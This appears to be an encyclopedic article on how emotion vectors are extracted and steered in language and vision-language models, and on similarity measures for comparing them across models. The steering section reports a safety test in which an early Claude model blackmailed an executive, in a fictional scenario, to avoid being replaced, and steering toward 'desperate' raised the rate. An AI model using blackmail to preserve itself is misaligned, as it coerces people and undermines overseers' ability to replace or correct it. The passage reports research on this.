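# How similar two neural networks must be for their internal emotion representations to be compared

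## Emotion representations in neural networks and what comparing them means

An emotion representation is a pattern of activity inside an artificial neural network that stands for an emotion concept such as fear or joy. Researchers have found such patterns in language models, which continue a text piece by piece, and in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The patterns are fairly easy to find and test within one model, but harder to compare between models because each network ends its training with its own internal code. Comparison matters in practice because a monitor built to detect "desperation" in one model is useful in another only if someone can find the corresponding pattern there.

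### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers per token, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from the list and from the lists at earlier positions in the text, then adds the result to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every token that could come next.

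At each layer, a model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, called activations. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and a width of 4,608, which produces 46 lists of 4,608 numbers for every token. One can treat each list as an arrow in a space of 4,608 dimensions. A direction in this space often has a meaning, though a single number in the list seldom means much on its own. The further the arrow extends along the direction for fear, for example, the more strongly the concept of fear is present at that point in the text. In a vision-language model, an extra component turns patches of an image into lists of the same length, which the layers process alongside the text.

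Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Two directions picked at random in 4,608 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015 in absolute value, so even 0.2 is far more than chance would give.

### How an emotion vector is made

Most of the recent work starts from a method that comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and 100 everyday topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They had Claude write twelve one-paragraph stories for each pairing of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion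 word and its direct synonyms. Without this rule, a vector made from texts full of the word "nervous" might represent only the word. The stories instead had to convey the emotion through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. For example, a nervous athlete paces outside the coach's office and keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged the results across all the stories for each emotion. This gave one list of numbers for "nervous", another for "proud", and so on.

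Those averages are still mostly alike, since every story is a short piece of English fiction, so the researchers subtracted the mean over all the emotions from each one. Because every emotion was written up on the same 100 topics, the subtraction also removes most of the topics' effect. The resulting vector for fear represents how fear differs from the other emotions on the list, and a different list would give a somewhat different vector.

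The last step is meant to reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion, which Sofroniew and colleagues noticed could still move the activations along a vector after the subtraction. They generated emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant (programming tasks, factual questions and how-to requests, without pleasantries) and applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the direction of greatest variation, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. From every emotion vector, they removed the top components that together explained half the variance in the neutral dialogues' activations. Their main findings also held without this step. Hollowell reports that the same step removed 18% of the vectors' variance in Gemma 2 27B.

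Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, use nearly the same recipe for stories and pictures. In compact form it is

$$v_e = \frac{(I - UU^\top)(\mu_e - \bar{\mu})}{\lVert (I - UU^\top)(\mu_e - \bar{\mu})\rVert}$$

Here $\mu_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of those averages over all the emotions, and $U$ holds the neutral directions. Multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes the part of the vector that lies along those directions. Dividing by the length then scales the vector to length one, so only its direction remains.

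All this happens separately at every layer. For most of their analyses, Sofroniew and colleagues used one layer about two-thirds of the way up, and others have done the same. To check that the vectors captured the intended concepts, they ran a large collection of unrelated documents through the model and found that the passages with the highest activation along each vector illustrated the matching emotion. They also varied a single number in an otherwise fixed sentence. When a user reported taking increasing doses of a painkiller, activation along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous.

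### Valence, arousal and the human ratings

Psychologists have long described emotions in two ways, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) explain both in *Emotions Where Art Thou* before looking for either in a model. Discrete theories hold that emotions are distinct kinds, such as Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Continuous theories treat each emotion as a point in a space with a few axes. Nearly all versions include valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is). Terror and misery are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and misery is low. James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published human ratings of emotion words on these scales in 1977, and most studies of language models compare their results with those ratings.

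Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed axes resembling valence and arousal without being given them. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the model's 171 emotion vectors. The first component, which explained 26% of the variance, had joy and contentment at one end and fear, sadness and anger at the other. The second, which explained 15%, separated calm and reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in the human ratings, positions on the first component correlated with human valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with human arousal at r = 0.66 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). At some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components, so it matched a single component less closely than valence did. Hollowell's replication and later ones also found valence to be the more robust axis in open models.

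The paper calls the result unsurprising and treats it as a sanity check, since even a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure. Hollowell's results partly support this. In Gemma 2 27B, the embedding table alone, before any layer has run, gives a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal.

Two models that each correlate with human ratings may still correlate only weakly with each other. If both correlate with human valence at 0.81, their valence scores for those words are guaranteed to correlate with each other only at about 0.31 or higher. At 0.66, the figure for arousal, the minimum is slightly below zero, so a positive correlation isn't guaranteed. The two axes together also cover 41% of the variance among the vectors, and the human ratings don't measure the rest. If two models both resemble people, that is a reason to expect them to resemble each other,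 but it doesn't replace comparing them directly.

### Steering

A pattern can accompany an emotion in the text without doing any work in the model. To find out whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and watching what changes. Xing and colleagues write the operation as

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,\bar{\rho}_\ell\, v_e$$

where $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, $v_e$ the emotion vector, $\bar{\rho}_\ell$ the average length of the activations at layer $\ell$, and $s$ the strength. A strength of 0.5 therefore adds a push half as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength pushes the other way. Scaling the push to the model's own activations also makes strengths roughly comparable between models whose activations differ in size.

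In their simplest test, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence beginning "He feels", with no information about who he was. Steering with an emotion vector reliably made the matching emotion word more probable and the others less. In a larger experiment, they asked the model to choose between 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud the elderly, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, then steered on the words describing half the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering correlated closely with how well activation along the vector had predicted the model's choices before steering (r = 0.85).

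Steering also affects higher-stakes behavior, such as blackmail. In one safety test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and receives information that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of only 0.05 raised that to 72%, and steering toward "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. Valence alone can't explain these changes, since steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both lowered the rate.

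In vision-language models given photographs of faces, Xing and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors, and vectors at right angles to them, barely changed the emotion readout. This suggests that the emotion vectors' effect isn't due only to the size of the push. In Claude, however, pushes at the upper end of the range began to obscure what the text was about, so a dramatic result at high strength is weaker evidence than a modest one at low strength.

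None of this makes a representation of fear evidence that the network feels fear. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, includes the same caveat near the beginning.

### The ways in which two models can be alike

Two neural networks can have the same design but different training texts, or the reverse, and each kind of similarity affects a comparison of their emotion representations differently.

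Architecture here means the type of network, its width, its depth, and the tokenizer that splits the text. Width sets a hard limit, since cosine similarity is undefined between a list of 4,608 numbers and a list of 4,096. When depths differ, it is unclear which layers to compare. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found that emotion representations sit in specific regions of a model, so a badly matched pair of layers could make two similar models look different. Comparing the layers two-thirds of the way through each network is a reasonable convention, but Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has, and two-thirds may not be the same stage of processing in every network. The tokenizer has a small effect too. If it splits words more finely, the 50th token comes earlier in the story,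 so an average that starts there includes sentences that another model's average leaves out.

Networks can also differ in what they learned to do. Most language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training by applying one set of emotion vectors to both. The pattern of activations just before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.83 between the two versions on neutral prompts and at 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised activation along vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered it along "playful" and "exuberant". The researchers did not test whether post-training had changed the vectors themselves.

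Another factor is the training data, which shapes the network, whereas the stories or pictures used to extract the vectors are only used to measure it afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the human-like arrangement of emotions in Claude to its training on text written by people. If they are right, any model trained on enough such text might develop a similar arrangement, whatever its design.

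The random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds still end up with different internal axes, because the numbering of the axes is arbitrary and training settles on one by chance. Swapping positions 5 and 900 of the residual stream in every part of the network that reads or writes them would not change what the network computes.

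Lineage is descent from shared weights or a shared teacher model. A base model and the assistant made from it share a lineage, but two models with the same architecture trained separately from scratch do not. People often use the word "family" for both lineage and architecture. The difference matters for comparability because models can inherit the arbitrary numbering of their axes from a shared starting point, but not from a shared architecture alone.

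Released models almost never differ in just one of these respects. Hollowell points out that the two models he compared, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B, differ in model family, in developer, and in whether they were post-trained, so he can't tell which of these caused any difference he found. The same caution applies when Xing and colleagues speak of "architectures", because their models are finished products of different developers and presumably differ in training data and post-training as well as in design. The measurement also has to stay the same, so *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses one extraction procedure and one numerical precision for all twelve models it compares, which come from six families.

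### Four meanings of "comparable"

How similar two networks must be depends on the purpose of the comparison. There are at least four possible purposes, and each requires a different degree of similarity.

The most demanding form of similarity is for the two models to share native coordinates. The fear vector of one model, taken as a raw list of numbers, then points the same way as the fear vector of the other and can be used in the other model unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues relied on this when they applied one set of vectors to Claude before and after post-training. Unrelated models do not share coordinates in this way. Xing and colleagues extracted vectors for Ekman's six emotions from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, two vision-language models with about eight billion parameters each. They found cosine similarities near zero between matching emotions, whether the vectors came from stories,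 photographs of faces or synthetic images.

A weaker requirement is that the emotions have the same relations to one another in both models. For example, fear might be close to surprise and far from happiness in both, even if the vectors for these emotions point in different directions. Representational similarity analysis tests this by measuring the distance between every pair of emotions within each model, then correlating the two sets of distances. The models don't need to have the same width, because their vectors are never compared directly. Xing and colleagues found their models very similar on this test, with a median correlation of 0.95 between models measured with the same stimuli. Changing the stimuli within a single model lowered the median to 0.66, so the choice of pictures or stories affected the relations more than the choice of model did. However, six emotions make only fifteen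 pairs, which is a small sample for a correlation.

Sofroniew and colleagues made two sets of emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking in a dialogue and one for the emotion of the other party. The two vectors for each emotion, such as fear or joy, are nearly at right angles, but the relations among all 171 emotions are highly similar in the two sets. Since this happens within one network, a cosine near zero between the fear vectors of two networks doesn't by itself show that they organize emotion differently.

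Another way to compare two models is to look for a translation, a rule that maps one model's vectors onto the other's. If the relations among the vectors agree perfectly and the vectors have the same lengths, a rotation or reflection can always do this. In real models the relations agree only roughly. With thousands of dimensions, a rule that can stretch as well as rotate can match almost any five vectors to any other five, so a good fit to the emotions used for fitting is weak evidence that the two models are similar. A better test is whether the rule predicts the vector for an emotion left out of the fitting. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL on five emotions and used it to predict the vector for a sixth, such as fear. The average cosine between the predicted and true vectors was 0.31, against nearly zero for random controls. The controls are essential because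 subtracting the mean over the six emotions makes their vectors sum to zero before rescaling, so the left-out vector is never wholly independent of the others. A stricter version avoids this problem by fitting the translation on ordinary photographs with no emotion labels, and it did better, with an average cosine of 0.47 for vectors derived from faces.

The last requirement is that a translated vector has the same effect on behavior in the new model as in the original. Adding a fear vector translated from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL's activations should make Qwen3-VL more likely to describe a face as fearful and less likely to call it happy or sad. Xing and colleagues report that translated vectors do steer in this way. Two vectors can have similar steering effects without a high cosine similarity. Within each of their models, vectors made from stories steered the interpretation of faces about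 as well as vectors made from faces, although the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.2 to 0.3. A vector's steering effect also can't be inferred from how well it predicts the model's choices. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, activation along the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted the model's choices about equally well at every layer, but steering with them changed those choices strongly only in the middle layers.

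## How representations of different models are compared

A comparison of two models usually begins with two tables. In table $X$, each row is an emotion and each column is one of model A's activation axes. Table $Y$ has the same emotions as rows and model B's activation axes as columns. For $n$ emotions and models of width $p$ and $q$, $X$ is $n \times p$ and $Y$ is $n \times q$. The rows must be in the same order in both tables, because most of the methods pair them one by one. The stories used to produce the rows can differ between the models, but then some of the differences between the tables come from the stories.

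The methods vary mainly in which differences between the tables they count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty measures and classifies them by which changes to a table leave the score the same. These changes include renumbering the axes, rotating or reflecting the whole table, multiplying every value by one factor, and shifting the origin. Invertible linear transformations can also stretch some directions and shrink others. The broadest class, affine transformations, combines any invertible linear transformation with a shift. Equivalent models look different if a measure ignores too few of these changes, and almost any two models look alike if it ignores too many.

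Two invented models with four emotions are enough to try the methods on. Model A has width 2 and model B has width 3.

| Emotion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Calm | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Sadness | (−1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Fear | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) |

To compare the vectors directly, we have to give A's vectors a third coordinate, which can be zero. The cosine similarity between A's and B's vectors is then 0 for each of joy, calm, sadness and fear, even though B's vectors are just A's rotated by 90 degrees. The direction of a network's axes is arbitrary, as the next section explains, so we can't infer anything from the four zeros about how either model organizes emotion.

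### Relations within each model

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it for comparing different kinds of measurement of the same stimuli. It starts with a dissimilarity matrix for each model, often one minus the cosine similarity of each pair of emotions, and then correlates the two matrices:

$$D^A_{ij} = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\left(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}\right) \text{ over all pairs } i<j$$

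Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. Four emotions make six pairs, and A and B agree on all six, so the score is 1. Now suppose the positions of fear and sadness in B were swapped.

| Pair | A, and B as given | B with sadness and fear exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sadness–fear | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Calm–fear | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Joy–fear | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Calm–sadness | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Joy–sadness | 2.0 | 1.6 |

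Four of the six pairs move two places in the ranking, but the rank correlation falls only to $1 - 6\cdot16/(6\cdot35) = 0.54$, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is still 0.72. A reader who saw either figure would probably conclude that the models broadly agree, although half of the emotions are in the wrong place.

Results also depend on the distance measure used inside each model. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used one minus the Pearson correlation, which subtracts from each vector the average of its components. That average depends on the choice of axes, so a rotation can change the score. Rotation doesn't affect cosine similarity, but shifting the origin does, so the result depends on whether the mean over the emotions was subtracted beforehand.

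Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. One subtracts from each column its mean over the emotions, multiplies every row by every other row to get an $n \times n$ table for each model, and measures how well the two tables agree. In the linear version this comes to

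$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotations, reflections, a change of overall scale and a shift of the origin don't affect it, and the widths can differ. For A and B it is 1. With sadness and fear exchanged it is still 0.90, well above the RSA score. Part of the reason is that the $n \times n$ tables include each emotion's product with itself, which is never negative, whereas RSA leaves the diagonal out.

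Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each model, with each pair weighted by the product of the variances its components explain. For emotion representations, this gives valence the most weight. If two models both had Claude Sonnet 4.5's proportions, with 26% of the variance on valence and 15% on arousal, agreement on valence would contribute about three times as much as agreement on arousal ($(0.26/0.15)^2 \approx 3$). Two models could therefore score high even if they differed in most of what distinguishes, say, guilt from shame.

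### Correlation and alignment

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's columns that correlate as highly as possible over the emotions. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower model has no columns left:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i \quad (p \le q)$$

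CCA can compare models of different widths, and its result doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of either model's representations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance gives every pair of models the same score when both models are at least as wide as the number of examples and the examples are linearly independent. A model of width 4,608 is far wider than the number of emotions in a set of 171, so plain CCA on emotion vectors will generally give perfect similarity regardless of what the models represent. The small example already shows the effect. Centered columns of four numbers lie in a three-dimensional space, where two planes always share a line, so one of the two canonical correlations is 1 under any pairing of emotions. With sadness and fear exchanged, the other is 0.34.

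Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce this problem. Singular vector CCA first reduces each table to its main principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, though *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses a fixed number, ten. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of one model's activations.

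Orthogonal Procrustes alignment asks how close a rotation or reflection $R$ can bring one table to the other:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \lVert XR - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. The singular value decomposition, $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, also gives the best rotation, $R = UV^\top$. The two tables must have the same width, which can be achieved by padding the narrower one with zeros or reducing both to the same number of principal components. The method preserves lengths and angles, so it can't remove a difference by stretching the activations. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) includes a scaled version that adds a factor for overall size, which is useful when one model's activations are simply larger.

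For A and B, Procrustes alignment recovers the 90-degree rotation and leaves no error. The best rotation is the same after the exchange. Joy and calm still match their counterparts exactly, but sadness and fear each have a cosine of 0.6 with theirs, which brings the average to 0.8. Unlike RSA and CKA, Procrustes alignment gives a result for each emotion, so it shows which two no longer match.

A fitted linear map drops the restriction to rotations. It is the matrix $W$ that best predicts B's activations from A's, and its score is the share of B's variance that it explains:

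$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert Y - XW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

Researchers first center both tables of activations, then fit a matrix $W$ that predicts one model's activations from the other's. The models can have different widths, but the score depends on the direction of prediction, since a wide model may predict a narrow one better than the reverse. For widths of 4,608 and 4,096, $W$ has almost 19 million entries, so researchers often penalize large entries to limit overfitting. The strength of the penalty they choose also affects the score.

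### Stitching and reference points

Unlike the methods described so far, which need only a table of emotion vectors, model stitching needs both models to process the same texts. Model A's early layers process a text, a fitted map converts the resulting activations, and model B's later layers finish the computation. This tests whether model B can use the converted activations, which is stricter than checking whether they numerically resemble model B's own.

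Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between models of different sizes from the same family. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and they fitted the upward map $T_\uparrow$ and the downward map $T_\downarrow$ together. For activations $a$ and $b$ of the two models on the same token, they minimized

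$$\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(a), b) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(b), a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)), a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)), b)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The last two terms reward maps that undo each other. When they moved a direction such as a steering vector, they used only the matrix, since a direction has no position for the constant to correct.

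The maps were judged by the stitched model's error in predicting the next token, where lower is better. GPT-2 small scores 3.07 alone and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Stitching the small model into the medium one gave 3.08, about the same as the small model alone. Stitching Gemma 2 2B (2.52) into Gemma 2 9B (2.36) gave 3.28, worse than either model alone. These scores are averages over ordinary web text, so they don't show how well the maps preserve representations of emotion in particular. Matching activations token by token also assumes that the two models split text into tokens in the same way, which models from different developers often don't.

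Relative representations avoid fitting altogether. Klabunde and colleagues' survey credits the idea to Luca Moschella and colleagues, who described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_m)\big)$$

Both models have to process the same references $a_1$ to $a_m$, but the models can differ in width. With joy and calm as references, sadness becomes (−1, −0.8) and fear becomes (−0.6, 0) in both model A and model B. Rotating or rescaling a model's representations does not change these values. They do depend on the references, however, and references that all resemble one another would distinguish very little.

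### Exchanged emotions

Swapping two neighboring emotions, such as sadness and fear, is a fairly mild error. It is worse to swap joy with sadness and calm with fear, which puts every pleasant emotion in B in the place of an unpleasant one. The table gives the scores of the five methods that compare tables of vectors. All five give 1 for the correct pairing.

| Method | Changes that leave the score alone | Equal widths | Sadness and fear exchanged | Pleasant and unpleasant exchanged |
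|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (cosine distance, rank correlation) | Rotation, reflection, the length of each vector | Not needed | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale, shift of origin | Not needed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | Any invertible linear map, shift of origin | Not needed | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes (mean cosine after alignment) | Rotation, reflection | Needed, or padding | 0.80 | 0.99 |
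| Linear map ($R^2$) | Any invertible linear map of A; rotation, reflection and scale of B | Not needed | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In both models, joy and calm are close together, sadness and fear are close together, and the two groups are far apart. Exchanging the groups is the worse error, but every method gives it the better score, because the result is close to a mirror image and all five methods count mirror images as matches. Forbidding reflections wouldn't help, because a rotation through a spare dimension can turn a flat pattern over.

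The example is tiny, and a larger set of emotions will usually be less symmetrical. Still, valence is the strongest axis in every model that researchers have examined in this way, and a pattern with one dominant axis looks much the same when that axis is reversed. The surest way to avoid matching the axis backwards is to compare the emotions with something else. If joy in both models is also close to texts about weddings and far from texts about funerals, the two ends of the axis can't have been swapped. Relative representations with neutral references do this, and so does an alignment fitted on texts or pictures not chosen for their emotion.

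### Held-out emotions

Two emotions are enough to show how a linear map can fit a wrong pairing. Take only joy and calm from model A, and pair joy with B's sadness and calm with B's fear. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0\\ -\tfrac{4}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

carries both exactly onto their false partners. The fit is perfect, and it would be just as perfect for any other two targets, because two independent vectors in a space of two dimensions place no limit on where a linear map can send them. In a space of 4,608 dimensions the same holds for up to 4,608 independent vectors, more than there are emotion words in any of these studies.

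Testing the false map on sadness and fear, which were left out of the fitting, reveals the error. The map sends A's sadness to (0, 1, 0), which is B's joy and has a cosine of −1 with B's sadness. It sends A's fear to a point whose cosine with B's fear is only 0.24. The map fitted on the correct pairs, joy with joy and calm with calm, predicts B's sadness and fear exactly.

A held-out emotion test leaves out each emotion in turn when fitting the map, then measures the cosine between that emotion's predicted and actual vectors in B. A useful further check is whether the predicted vector for fear, for example, is closer to B's fear vector than to B's vectors for other emotions, because a map that captured only valence would place fear among the unpleasant emotions and still get a fairly high cosine.

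Subtracting the mean over all the emotions can spoil a test that predicts a held-out emotion. The vectors then add up to zero, so any linear map that fits all but one of them exactly will also predict the missing one exactly, even if the pairs used for fitting are scrambled. Rescaling the vectors to length one weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. A control that shuffles only the pairs used for fitting can reveal the problem. If the shuffled map predicts the held-out emotion as well as the real one does, the prediction succeeds because the mean was subtracted. Replacing model B's vectors with unrelated random ones won't reveal the problem, since that control scores near zero either way. One can avoid the problem by computing the mean without the held-out emotion, or by fitting the map on unlabeled material, as Xing and colleagues did.

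A low score doesn't prove that the models differ. If much of fear's vector lies outside the span of the other emotions' vectors, the fitting data don't determine where the map should send that part. The coverage score, described in a later section, measures this.

### Chance scores and their correction

CKA can also be misleading for small sets. Suppose that each model's emotion vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Each vector's dot product with itself is then the same number, and the dot product of any two different vectors is zero. Reordering the emotions doesn't change this table of dot products, so linear CKA is exactly 1 however one model's emotions are paired with the other's. With RSA the failure is easier to notice, because all the distances are equal and the correlation is undefined.

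The case matters because vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles by default. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation, which they take from earlier statistical work, for the score of two unrelated random tables. If both have width $P$ and $N$ rows, it reduces to

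$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

The CKA score expected by chance from pure noise is 0.96 for 171 emotions at width 4,608, and above 0.99 for six emotions. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 41,000 vectors per model. Real emotion vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance score should be lower than that of pure noise, but a published CKA of 0.95 on a few dozen emotion vectors means little until their chance score has been calculated.

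Murphy and colleagues compare two corrections to ordinary CKA. The RV2 coefficient deletes the diagonal of each model's table of inner products, which holds each emotion's product with itself. These products are positive in both models and carry no information about the pairing. Debiased CKA replaces the sums in the formula with an unbiased estimate, runs from −1 to 1, and also works with nonlinear versions of CKA. When they compared a random table of 1,024 rows and columns with other random tables of up to 250,000 columns, ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while both corrected scores stayed near zero. In a test on recordings of brain activity, shuffling the recordings so that the images no longer matched barely lowered ordinary CKA, while the debiased score for the shuffled data was zero.

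The correction removes the inflated chance score but doesn't help CKA detect exchanged emotions. In the four-emotion example with sadness and fear exchanged, debiased CKA is about 0.97, higher than the uncorrected 0.90.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of one table many times, recompute the score each time, and count how often a shuffled score $s^{(k)}$ reaches the observed one:

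$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

for $K$ shuffles. They then rescale the score so that everything below a chosen threshold of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

Four emotions have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be checked. A perfect RSA score occurs in one of the 24, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with four emotions. A score of 0.54 or more occurs in six of them, so 0.54 is no evidence of similarity here. Six emotions have 720 orders, which allows much stronger conclusions. Trying every order also helps to detect exchanged emotions, because some pairing that doesn't match the labels will then score higher than the one that does. In the example, reversing the exchange of sadness and fear raises RSA from 0.54 to 1. Reversing the exchange of pleasant and unpleasant emotions raises CKA only from 0.99 to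 1, a difference that a little noise would hide.

Gröger and colleagues show that searching over layers also inflates similarity scores. Since nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 46 layers each have 2,116 pairs of layers, and the highest of 2,116 chance scores can be well above the average. To correct for this, researchers can repeat the whole search on each shuffled table and compare the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. A study that chooses its layers beforehand, for example at two-thirds of the depth, doesn't have this problem.

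Measures that count shared neighbors depend less on width. If we list the ten emotions nearest to each emotion in both models, the overlap expected by chance is $10/(n-1)$, or about 6% for 171 emotions, regardless of width. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to published evidence that large models converge, most of the trend in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about neighbors remained. For emotions, though, neighbor lists are coarse. In the four-emotion example, swapping sadness and fear leaves each emotion's nearest neighbor unchanged, so the overlap is still complete.

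### Tests of the measures themselves

A simple way to test a similarity measure is to apply it to pairs of representations whose similarity is already known. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same design and different random seeds, then used each measure to match layers in one network to the corresponding layers in another. The matches were correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with a fitted linear map, and 1.4% with mean CCA. On transformers, where all the layers have the same width, every measure did reasonably well, so the gap may apply more to the image networks than to the language models of interest here.

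Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also tested whether a measure is sensitive to the loss of important information from a representation. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. The baseline for each measure was the distance between two copies of BERT with different seeds. The CKA distance between the original and damaged layers exceeded this baseline only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then, a simple classifier using the layer could tell positive from negative film reviews only 63% of the time, down from 80% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline with about 85% of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

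But projection-weighted CCA did badly on the opposite test. It rated the seventh layers of two copies with different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer within the same copy. Across all their language tests, Ding and colleagues correlated each measure's distances with differences in performance. The average correlations were close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA, and Procrustes was the most consistent. No measure predicted which models would fail on unusual numerical questions.

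The deletion result calls for caution when using CKA to compare emotion representations. If the directions that distinguish emotions are not among the largest in a model's activations, two models can get a high CKA on general text and still represent emotion differently. Running CKA on the emotion vectors themselves avoids this problem, but it leaves few rows to compare, which again inflates the scores expected by chance.

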